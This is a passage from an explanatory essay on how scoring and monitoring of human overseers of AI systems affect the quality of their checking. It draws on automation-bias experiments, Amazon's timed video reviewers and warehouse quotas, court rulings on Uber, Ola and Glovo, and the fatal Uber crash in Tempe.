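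Monitoring seems able to change a specific, well-measured behaviour. Siegel and colleagues describe a field experiment in which airline captains reduced their fuel consumption, especially when they had a definite target. An airline can measure fuel directly, but a depot has no similar way to count wrong labels that nobody noticed.

### Rule-breaking and being watched by software

Monitoring may also weaken an overseer's reasons for checking carefully. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and deliberately working slowly. The survey can't show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, since employers may monitor places where people already break rules. In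 a later experiment with 200 employees, the researchers told half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. The employees who expected surveillance cheated more than the others.

Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and participants under surveillance tended to assign that responsibility to whoever was in charge of the surveillance. An overseer who thinks this way might confirm a doubtful label, assuming the scoring program will correct it. The effect shrank when participants felt that the organisers treated them fairly, for example by paying a promised reward. Thiel and colleagues give no effect sizes in the article, but Siegel and colleagues' analysis found a small average correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, 0.09 across 11 samples. That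 average includes a study by Thiel's own group.

Thiel and colleagues acknowledge, however, that monitoring can deter a specific offence, such as theft by restaurant workers, when workers know that being caught on camera will lead to dismissal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* summarises work by the economists James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and colleagues, who distinguish employees who cheat whenever they stand to gain from those who hold back out of conscience. Strict monitoring may restrain the first group but sour the second group's attitude to the employer. A depot could therefore get more honest work from its worst checkers but lose some goodwill among its best.

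People may perform worse when they think an AI, rather than a person, is monitoring them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes two laboratory experiments in which students on a video call invented ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI" monitored them. The "AI" was an account the researchers had set up. Three minutes in, each group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Students who believed an AI was judging them performed worse and criticised the surveillance more than those monitored by the research assistant. The experiments had 157 and 117 participants. Neither included an unmonitored group, so they can't show whether human surveillance helped or hurt.

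In a further experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Algorithmic surveillance provoked less resistance when its stated purpose was to help them improve than when it was to evaluate them. The experiment measured only intentions in an imagined job, though, and real feedback can feel like pressure. In Siegel and colleagues' data, monitoring was more strongly linked to stress when the system gave feedback (0.27) than when it did not (−0.02).

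### Deference to AI without any scoring

Overseers may defer to an AI even when nobody rewards them for it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of five out of ten on a pupil's exercise. In a harsh version the work deserved eight, and in a lenient version it deserved two. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the five, and others that an algorithm had.

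When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark in the end. Those who thought it came from an algorithm were 1.58 points away, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points, or 22% (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an algorithm, a difference that chance could easily produce.

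Both groups left much of an obvious error in place, so the AI label made an existing problem worse. The experiment also shows why a single catch rate can mislead. A school that scored teachers on their average accuracy could miss that unfairly low marks were the ones teachers left in place when an AI had given them. In insurance or content moderation, a similar bias could let wrong refusals through more often than wrong approvals.

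Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. That explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because they asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, and because teachers in both versions rated algorithmic graders as less able than human ones. The extra deference appeared among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that these teachers differ from their colleagues.

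Other experiments suggest that bad advice can mislead people even on easy tasks. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Those helped by a biased AI made more errors than people working alone on the images the AI got wrong, and almost none on the other images.

Warning people about AI errors may help a little. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had been warned reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%), and participants who reported noticing errors did not necessarily correct them. Still, a warning costs much less than a monitoring system.

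Skilled people can miss errors both when they review an AI's output and when they work with it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to reproduce published social science results and look for mistakes in the code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results and teams using ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91%, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. Newer models might narrow or reverse that gap.

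These experiments do not test time pressure. Goulas and colleagues think time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on an AI or prompt stronger independent judgement. The airport screeners' results are some field evidence that a fast pace hurts. The pace may also change how people search. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's weak points. The depot formula leaves this out because it treats every second of looking as equally well directed.

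### When accountability improves checking

The best case for holding overseers to account comes from experiments on automated aids in aviation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two mistakes in a simulated flight task: missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it, and following the aid when better information contradicted it. Participants made fewer of these mistakes when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

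This doesn't necessarily carry over to professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried something similar with airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). Telling the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, though they may already have been more careful pilots. An employer can impose a score much more easily than it can make people feel accountable.

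In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological experiments, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, cares about how they decide and has not revealed its own view. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift their own views towards it. When they learn of the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have done.

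An agreement score meets almost none of these conditions. Dana sees the preferred answer on the screen before she decides, and nobody asks how she reached her own answer. A senior checker who asked her to explain a few decisions each week, without first revealing the right answers, would come much closer to meeting them.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for process from accountability for outcome. If the company judges Dana by outcomes alone, she gets credit for a careless "clear" on a parcel that happens to be safe, and blame for a careful one on a battery whose damage no photograph could show. Judging her process would mean asking whether she looked at the right parts of the image and what made her doubt the label. That takes more of a supervisor's time, and a confident talker may do well at it without catching more errors, so the company would still need to know her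 catch rate.

### Which monitoring is likely to help

None of these studies randomly assigned overseers of an AI to different scoring rules and counted the errors they caught, so the predictions below combine theory with evidence from related kinds of work.

| Kind of monitoring | Likely effect on checking | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tight time targets with few audits | Worse | Multitask theory; airport field data on pace, though not on targets |
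| Scoring by agreement with the AI | Worse | Arithmetic of the score; laboratory work on accountability |
| Activity tracking with no stated purpose | No gain, possibly more stress | Laboratory and field studies of other work |
| Seeded errors, scored together with false alarms | Better, for the kinds of error planted | Field use with airport screeners, not with overseers of AI |
| Having to justify decisions to someone whose view is unknown | Better | Mostly laboratory; imposed accountability had no clear effect on pilots |
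| Feedback for the overseer's own use | Less resistance, unknown effect on accuracy | Online experiment with an imagined job |

A company can still use timing to find decisions that are too fast. Nobody can inspect a photograph in half a second, so a run of half-second confirmations would give a supervisor good reason to ask about them. A published minimum would be easy to defeat, because an overseer could wait three seconds without looking at the parcel, but it would at least stop rewarding overseers who don't wait.

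## Warehouses: timed reviewers of camera footage

Amazon employs people in India and Costa Rica to check an AI system's interpretation of video from its warehouses, and software times their work. Their position is close to Dana's, except that they look at shelves instead of parcels. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) describes the work using interviews, under changed names, with 33 current and former employees, 21 of them video reviewers. Amazon spokesman Steve Kelly replied that the journalists had picked "a handful of anecdotes" that did not represent most of the team. People who agree to talk to reporters may well be unhappier than their colleagues, so the interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how most reviewers feel about it.

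### From the shelf to the reviewer

At a warehouse in Beaumont, California, robots carry tall shelving units to workers called stowers, who put products on them. Amazon needs a record of where each product went so that another worker can find it later. Stowers used to rely on handheld scanners for this. In 2020 a warehouse in Bolton, England, was introducing a camera system, known inside Amazon as Nike, that made the scanners largely unnecessary and was supposed to save some seconds on each item. It works like this:

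1. The stower puts a product on the shelf in view of three cameras, using what Amazon calls "clean and straight movements".
2. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, registers where the product is.
3. If the software can't tell, it sends the video to a reviewer.
4. The reviewer decides whether the stower put the product away successfully and marks its place on the shelving unit.
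5. The software learns from the reviewer's answer.

The reviewers therefore oversee an AI that watches other workers. Two former employees told the Bureau that reviewers could also report "stow etiquette" problems when they saw a stower break a rule on camera.

Accounts differ on what happens to such reports. Jade, a former supervisor in California, said she often started her day with error reports from earlier shifts, which included photographs of stowers' violations. She said there were 30 or 40 rules, many of the reports came from the camera system, and enough errors could lead to a "write-up", a formal disciplinary warning. Kelly said that Amazon does not use Nike data to coach workers on etiquette violations and that the cameras serve only to keep track of inventory. He also said that managers and employees see stowing metrics, to identify "strengths and opportunities for growth". His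 denial of coaching on etiquette does not rule out other uses of the same data, but it does contradict Jade's account of where the write-ups came from.

### What the numbers imply

A reviewer whose takt, or average time per video, gets too high may face retraining, disciplinary action or dismissal. Managers also track accuracy, with targets between 95% and 99.5%, and software logs any inactivity outside breaks. Nitara, a reviewer in Bengaluru, failed her probation because she missed her accuracy target.

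Reviewers get through up to 8,000 videos a day. A nine-hour shift includes an hour and a half of breaks, so at that rate they have about 3.4 seconds per video. The Bureau also obtained a ranking of 25 reviewers whose average times ranged from 5.7 to 13 seconds, with the bottom four names in red.

| Pace | Seconds per video | Videos in 7.5 hours | Errors allowed at a 95% target | Errors allowed at a 99.5% target |
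|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported daily total | 3.4 | 8,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Fastest in the ranking | 5.7 | about 4,700 | about 237 | about 24 |
| Slowest in the ranking | 13 | about 2,100 | about 104 | about 10 |

Even the fastest person in the ranking would have finished only about 4,700 videos in a normal day, or 6,000 in one of the 11-hour shifts that Amazon runs before Christmas. So the 8,000 figure probably comes from a different queue with shorter or easier videos. Videos last from two seconds to two minutes, which also makes the ranking hard to interpret. A reviewer could be in red because she is careful or slow, or because she happened to get long videos.

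If Amazon marks the four lowest-ranked reviewers in red, the same four could stay there even if everyone on the team saved a second per video. With a fixed limit of, say, ten seconds per video, a slow reviewer would at least know when she was fast enough.

Because Amazon measures accuracy as well as speed, reviewers can't just click through the queue. But reviewers may miss the strictest accuracy target, 99.5%, through bad luck. If an auditor rechecks 100 videos, a single mistake puts the reviewer below the target, and a reviewer who is right 99.5% of the time has about a 39% chance of making at least one.

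Reviewers had different views of the pace. Jiyan, a former reviewer in India, found the targets manageable and was bothered more by the monotony. Others reported headaches, eye pain and worsening eyesight. Thiago, who checked images from a system that enforced social distancing during the pandemic, got a new image every six seconds or less and said he couldn't look to the side without losing time. He had about six minutes a day to rest his eyes and ten more for the bathroom. A reviewer for Amazon's checkout-free shops got four extra minutes for the bathroom. Amazon said that its employees may use the bathroom as needed and that the software encourages reviewers to take short breaks.

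Sudip Bhattacharya, a public health researcher, told the Bureau that people doing this work should leave the screen every 20 to 30 minutes. The airport screeners' performance declined rapidly in busy shifts, which is another reason for breaks. If the same happens to video reviewers, a target that discourages breaks would reduce the accuracy Amazon is asking for, though the Bureau did not measure this.

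### The errors that nobody reviews

Amazon says the algorithm is 95% accurate and that the remaining cases need manual checks. But the 5% of cases it gets wrong aren't necessarily the ones it flags as doubtful. It may flag correct records for review while leaving errors unflagged.

Suppose the software settles 950 of 1,000 stowed products and sends the other 50 to reviewers. If 1% of its confident records are wrong, about 9.5 errors never reach a reviewer. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time add another 2.5, for a total of 12. Raising their accuracy to 99.5% would cut their errors to 0.25, but the total would still be about 10. The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 0.1% of the confident records were wrong, reviewers would be the larger source of mistakes and a stricter target would make more sense.

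To find out which is true, Amazon would have to send reviewers some of the videos that the software classified with high confidence. Likewise, someone who remotely helps a warehouse robot grasp awkward items can't catch its high-confidence picks of the wrong item if the software refers only low-confidence cases to them.

### One wrong record

Imagine that a stower puts a phone charger in the third compartment of a shelving unit while her arm blocks the cameras' view. The software can't tell where the charger went, so it sends the video to a reviewer near the bottom of the ranking. After four seconds he marks the second compartment. The next day a picker, who collects products for customers' orders, looks in the second compartment and finds no charger.

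| Person | Chance to catch the error | Likely effect on their score | What they would need to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stower | Knows where the charger is, but may never see the record | Possibly a stowing error | The video, and the news that a reviewer judged it |
| Reviewer | Could have looked longer | A better average time, and lower accuracy if someone audits this video | The auditor's answer and the reason for it |
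| Picker | Finds the error a day late | Lost time while searching | A manager who believes that the record was wrong |

The reviewer benefits from his mistake unless an auditor happens to check this video. The picker may suffer for it, though she did nothing wrong and is the only one of the three with direct evidence that the record is false. Her discovery would be very useful if it were used to correct the reviewer's accuracy score and the training data. Otherwise, the software is trained to record a charger in the third compartment as being in the second.

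None of them is well placed to explain this to the others. Only one of the nine stowers the Bureau interviewed knew that footage from the station could be sent abroad for review. A stower who does not know that another person judged the video can hardly ask for that judgement to be checked. The reviewers can see the stowers, but some were unsure what Amazon did with the answers they gave. If the software had been confident of the wrong compartment, no one would have reviewed the video, and a manager might have read the record as the stower's mistake.

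### Time off task and automatic warnings

Warehouse supervisors are in a related position, because they have to decide whether to accept the warnings that software generates about workers. The software measures each worker's "rate", the number of items handled per hour, and "time off task", Amazon's name for idle time outside breaks.

Public argument over how much of a decision this is began in 2019, when The Verge obtained a letter that a lawyer for Amazon had sent to the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. The letter, dated September 4, 2018, answered a worker's complaint about his dismissal. Lecher (2019) reported in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system* that the lawyer wrote that Amazon's system generates warnings and terminations over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". CBS News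 reported that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, which was roughly a tenth of the workforce and about one worker every working day.

Amazon gave a different account once the letter was public. According to the news site Technical.ly, it told reporters that supervisors can override the process and that workers in the bottom 5% get retraining. It also said that the number of such dismissals had fallen over two years. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company said that its outside lawyer had got the matter wrong. Each account suited its occasion, since a company defending a dismissal before a labour board benefits if no supervisor singled the worker out, and one accused of firing people by robot benefits if a supervisor was in charge.

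*Tracked & Targeted* (Gangadharan, Arberry and colleagues, 2023) supports something between the two. It draws on interviews with 21 current and former Amazon workers, including managers, conducted in partnership with organisations that campaign for these workers. Managers are notified automatically when someone's scan rate drops below a threshold. A program called ADAPT (Associate Development and Performance Tracker) compares the number of tasks a worker completes with customer demand at that location, so the required rate goes up on busy days. Workers who fall short receive an automated write-up, and repeated write-ups can lead to dismissal.

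A manager who wants to overrule a write-up needs to know why the worker stopped scanning. Isaac, a former stower in Michigan, told the Bureau that he got a written warning after about four minutes of time off task. He had felt unwell and gone to get medication and use the bathroom at the end of his break. Unlike Dana, whose scoring program gives her no one to explain herself to, Isaac gave his reasons to a manager, but the warning stood. His account doesn't show whether the manager lacked the power to withdraw it, disbelieved him, or thought the rule should apply anyway.

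Managers may also lack the time to check the software's version of events. Gangadharan and colleagues combine several people's accounts into composite characters to protect them from retaliation. One of these characters, a picker, complains of young managers who can't keep up with teams of 30 or 40 people. A manager with that many notifications has little time to investigate each one, and it is easier to accept what the software reports. The Greek teachers often accepted a wrong mark too, though they didn't have such a caseload.

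The incentives would be worse if Amazon also scored managers on how many of the software's warnings they delivered, because each waived warning would then count against the manager, much as an override counts against Dana. Amazon says supervisors can override the process, but that doesn't settle whether it scores them this way, and overrides may be rare in practice. Useful evidence would be how often managers withdraw warnings and what happens to those who withdraw many.

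Workers can also manipulate the measure. Another composite character describes workers who swipe out of the scanner's app and then scan an item, which restarts the timer and hides a pause. A manager who trusts the record would think these workers were busier than Isaac.

### California's warehouse quota law

California's AB 701, which took effect on January 1, 2022, is meant to give workers the information they need to dispute such numbers. The September 3, 2021 text of the California Legislature's *AB-701 Warehouse distribution centers* (2021) covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a specified speed at which an employee must work, or a specified amount the employee must handle within a set time, to avoid adverse action such as discipline.

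The employer has to describe each quota in writing, along with the penalty for missing it. A quota may not prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, walking to and using the bathroom, or following safety rules. Time spent following safety rules counts as productive time. An employer may not punish a worker for missing an undisclosed quota. A worker who believes that a quota caused a missed break or a safety violation can demand the last 90 days of their own speed data, and the employer has 21 days to provide it. If the employer takes action against a worker within 90 days of the worker's first request of the year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

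Amari, a stower in Beaumont, told the Bureau in 2022 that managers had stopped regularly reprimanding people about their rates. The effect was weaker elsewhere. *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2024) announced penalties of $5,901,700 against Amazon for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. State investigators had counted 59,017 violations between October 20, 2023 and March 9, 2024, at $100 each. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that these affected nearly 3,000 workers, which works out to about one violation per worker per week. The penalties were $4.7 million for the Moreno Valley warehouse and $1.2 million for the one in Redlands.

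The labor commissioner's office told CalMatters (2024) that workers had been disciplined without knowing why. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* includes one worker's account, provided by a labor group that took part in the investigation. She said she was written up for missing a target by one point, without knowing what the target was. Other employers seem to have found the law easier to follow. The commissioner told ABC7 that her department had made 650 compliance visits and found "overwhelming compliance" among many of them.

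Amazon appealed, telling Fortune (2024) that it has no fixed quotas. It argued to the state that it had nothing to disclose because it evaluates workers against their peers. The wording of the 2021 law partly supports this argument, because a comparison with peers doesn't specify a speed in advance. But a worker who can be disciplined for being slower than her peers still has to reach some speed, and she can't know what it is until they have finished. The commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, said the peer-to-peer system was exactly the kind the law was meant to prevent. Her reading of the law's purpose seems better. In June 2024 the appeal was still awaiting a hearing.

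New York, Oregon and Washington have since adopted similar laws, KQED reports. AB 701 would do little for the video reviewers, even if Amazon moved them to California, because it protects people who work at warehouses, and someone who watches a warehouse from an office may not qualify. It would also be limited help to the stower with the missing charger, because the data she could request cover speed and exclude qualitative assessments of her work.

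### The French case

France approached Amazon's monitoring as a question of data protection. In December 2023 the regulator CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's large French warehouses, €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators, calculated from workers' scanners, that it considered unlawful:

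- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker scanned a product less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" recorded periods of ten minutes or more without a scan.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL objected that the last two could force workers to justify even a very short pause. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators for every worker for 31 days. CNIL argued that supervisors can help someone in difficulty, or move people to a busier task, using real-time data and weekly summaries, without every detail of the past month.

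Amazon publicly called the findings factually incorrect. It said that Stow Machine Gun protected quality and safety by showing when people stowed products too fast to inspect them, and that the idle-time indicator helped it spot serious problems in the flow of goods. It still promised to drop Stow Machine Gun and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes.

On December 23, 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, sided with Amazon on much of the dispute and cut the fine to €15 million. According to the digest of national rulings in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court held that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or on their right to healthy and safe conditions. But the court upheld the objection to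 keeping all the indicators for 31 days.

The court reasoned, in passages quoted by the trade outlet PPC Land, that Stow Machine Gun put no pressure on anyone to work faster, because it reported only actions that were suspiciously close together. The court also noted that the idle-time indicator ignored pauses of ten minutes or less. It treated latency as a measure of the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. This is much narrower than CNIL's description, which may partly explain why the court and CNIL disagreed. Amazon did not contest CNIL's other findings, including that it had failed to inform temporary workers properly and had secured its video surveillance software poorly.

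Stow Machine Gun flagged workers who stowed products too quickly, and a flag on half-second confirmations would do the same for people who oversee an AI. Amazon's ranking of video reviewers tends to favor speed instead, because it puts the shortest average time at the top. The French ruling suggests that an employer in France could lawfully use such a narrow flag, although the court was considering scanners used to stow products, not screens used to check an AI.

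The retention ruling is harder to apply when a worker wants to challenge a score. Deleting detailed records protects workers from managers who search for old pauses, but it may also destroy evidence that a pause had a good reason. California gives workers a right to 90 days of their own speed data, while the French court found that Amazon had not justified keeping its indicators for 31 days. An employer could address both concerns by deleting routine records early and keeping those that led to a warning until the worker has had a chance to contest it.

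## Ride-hailing and automated cars: suspension reviewers and safety drivers

A group of ride-hailing drivers from Britain and one from Portugal also went to court for their records, suing Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor, in Amsterdam. Part of the dispute concerned the employees who had reviewed the software's accusations of fraud. Like Dana, those employees were overseers, but if they carelessly confirmed an accusation, a driver could lose their living.

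### The Uber and Ola rulings

Uber's software searches for signs of fraud, such as irregular trips or the use of other software to manipulate the driver app. Uber notified the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Nobody from the company contacted them in person, according to the summary of the ruling in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber also told them its decision was final.

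European data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so Uber's defence depended on its human reviewers. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków examined the flags and that two members had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on April 4, 2023. According to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted in law as solely automated. Uber had not shown that its reviewers had any real influence on the outcome, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

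Requiring two people to agree is a weaker check than it sounds if both read the same trip record, because they will tend to make the same mistake. A driver who circles a block because the police have closed a street may look, in the data, like one who is padding the fare. Asking the driver would add information that neither the software nor a second reviewer has.

In 2021 the lower court in the Ola case found that Ola's software had made deductions from drivers' earnings without human involvement. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said this was the first time to his knowledge that a court had found workers subject to automated decisions in the legal sense. The finding gave the drivers the right to demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. On appeal, they also won information about the "fraud probability score" and "earnings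 profile" that Ola assigned to them.

The Uber drivers won their appeal but did not immediately get an explanation. The court ordered Uber to disclose which factors had counted against them and roughly how much weight each carried. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, from the EU agency Eurofound, reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases and imposed penalties, with another €4,000 due for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Uber replied that the cases involved "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to a news report collected in Business & Human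 Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

A fraud flag can be wrong more often than its accuracy suggests, because most drivers are honest. Suppose a company has 100,000 drivers and 1% of them commit fraud. Its software flags 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters get a flag.
- 990 of the 99,000 honest drivers get one too.

A reviewer who confirms every flag would close 990 honest drivers' accounts and have a perfect agreement score. If only one in ten of those drivers manages to appeal, the company will hear from 99 of them, and the other 891 will look like actual fraudsters. These numbers are invented, and a better detector would produce far fewer false flags, but a company can't measure its detector's accuracy by how often reviewers agree with it.

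### Glovo and the appeals that follow

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found a similar lack of human review at Foodinho, which runs the delivery company Glovo's Italian business. Foodinho's software gave couriers an "excellence score", which affected who could book the better shifts first. In 2021 the Garante fined the company €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to get a person to intervene or to contest a decision. It began another investigation after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and Glovo sent him an automated message saying it had closed his account. In November 2024 that investigation ended with a €5 million fine, and the Garante again found that the company had not given couriers the right to human intervention in its automated systems, including the one that assigned orders.

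An appeal can catch an error that the first reviewer missed. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025), and close to half of those who had been deactivated said that the company later cleared them. That figure probably overstates how well appeals work, because a survey of people doing platform work will miss many who lost their accounts for good. The proportion is still worrying, since a careful first review should have cleared many of these workers before they lost any income. Since February 2025, some drivers in Australia have been able to challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, an independent tribunal, so judging the reviewers' work is no longer always left to the company.

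Little seems to be public about how the companies measure these reviewers. The Dutch and Italian cases concerned decisions about drivers and couriers, and published accounts mention no time limits, accuracy scores or agreement targets for the reviewers. It would be useful to know how many flags a reviewer handles an hour, how many they reject and what happens when an appeal proves them wrong. If a company blames reviewers for the fraudsters they let through but not for the honest drivers they suspend, confirming the flag is safer for them even without an agreement score.

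### The Tempe crash

A safety driver oversees an automated car by watching the road and taking over when the software fails. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, was at the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents and does not assign legal fault.

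The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
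| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; delays braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not work out that she was moving sideways across the road, so it kept treating her as stationary or as traffic in the next lane. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely met people doing so.

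Uber added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the software waited in case it had made a mistake or the operator took over. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. No alert sounded when the delay began, so the operator could use that second only if she was already watching the road.

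The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its standard braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that an ordinary car of the same model would stop in time or slow down considerably.

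### One operator and a camera

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. The second person could also see whether the operator was paying attention, and no one was doing that for the operator in Tempe.

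She had placed her personal phone in the lower part of the centre console. A video service's records show that her account streamed a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

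A camera inside the car had recorded all of this. Uber's managers could watch such footage, but no AI analysed it. The company said its random spot-checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had violated the phone policy. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had viewed this operator's footage before the crash.

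Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can say whether the 18 came from 20 checks, which would suggest that phone use was common, or from 2,000, which would suggest that it was rare. Either way, the company knew that some operators used phones while they were supposed to be watching the road.

A supervisor might have noticed a problem with this operator from a short clip. In the last three minutes she looked down roughly once every eight seconds, so one minute of footage would have shown seven or eight glances. The supervisor might still have hesitated, because the phone was out of the camera's view and operators sometimes had to look at the tablet for work. But the tablet recorded when an operator touched it, and it recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

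Her employment record showed no sign of this. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode and had never been reprimanded. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, based on "professionalism, collaboration, and initiative/ownership", none of which directly measures whether an operator is watching the road.

### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing causes at Uber, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture: inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing causes it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired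 by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide the next year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had said that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on a company phone. She had told NTSB investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

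There are good reasons for holding her responsible. Uber had trained her, its policy banned phones, and any driver knows the danger of looking away from the road at 44 mph. She could have left the phone in her bag. She had both the control and the knowledge that Porter and colleagues' test for moral responsibility requires, so she is less sympathetic than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. Charging a company over a death is also harder than charging a driver, because prosecutors have to connect the death to a criminal decision or failure within the company. No one at Uber chose to let an operator watch television, and each of the company's choices had an engineering or operational reason.

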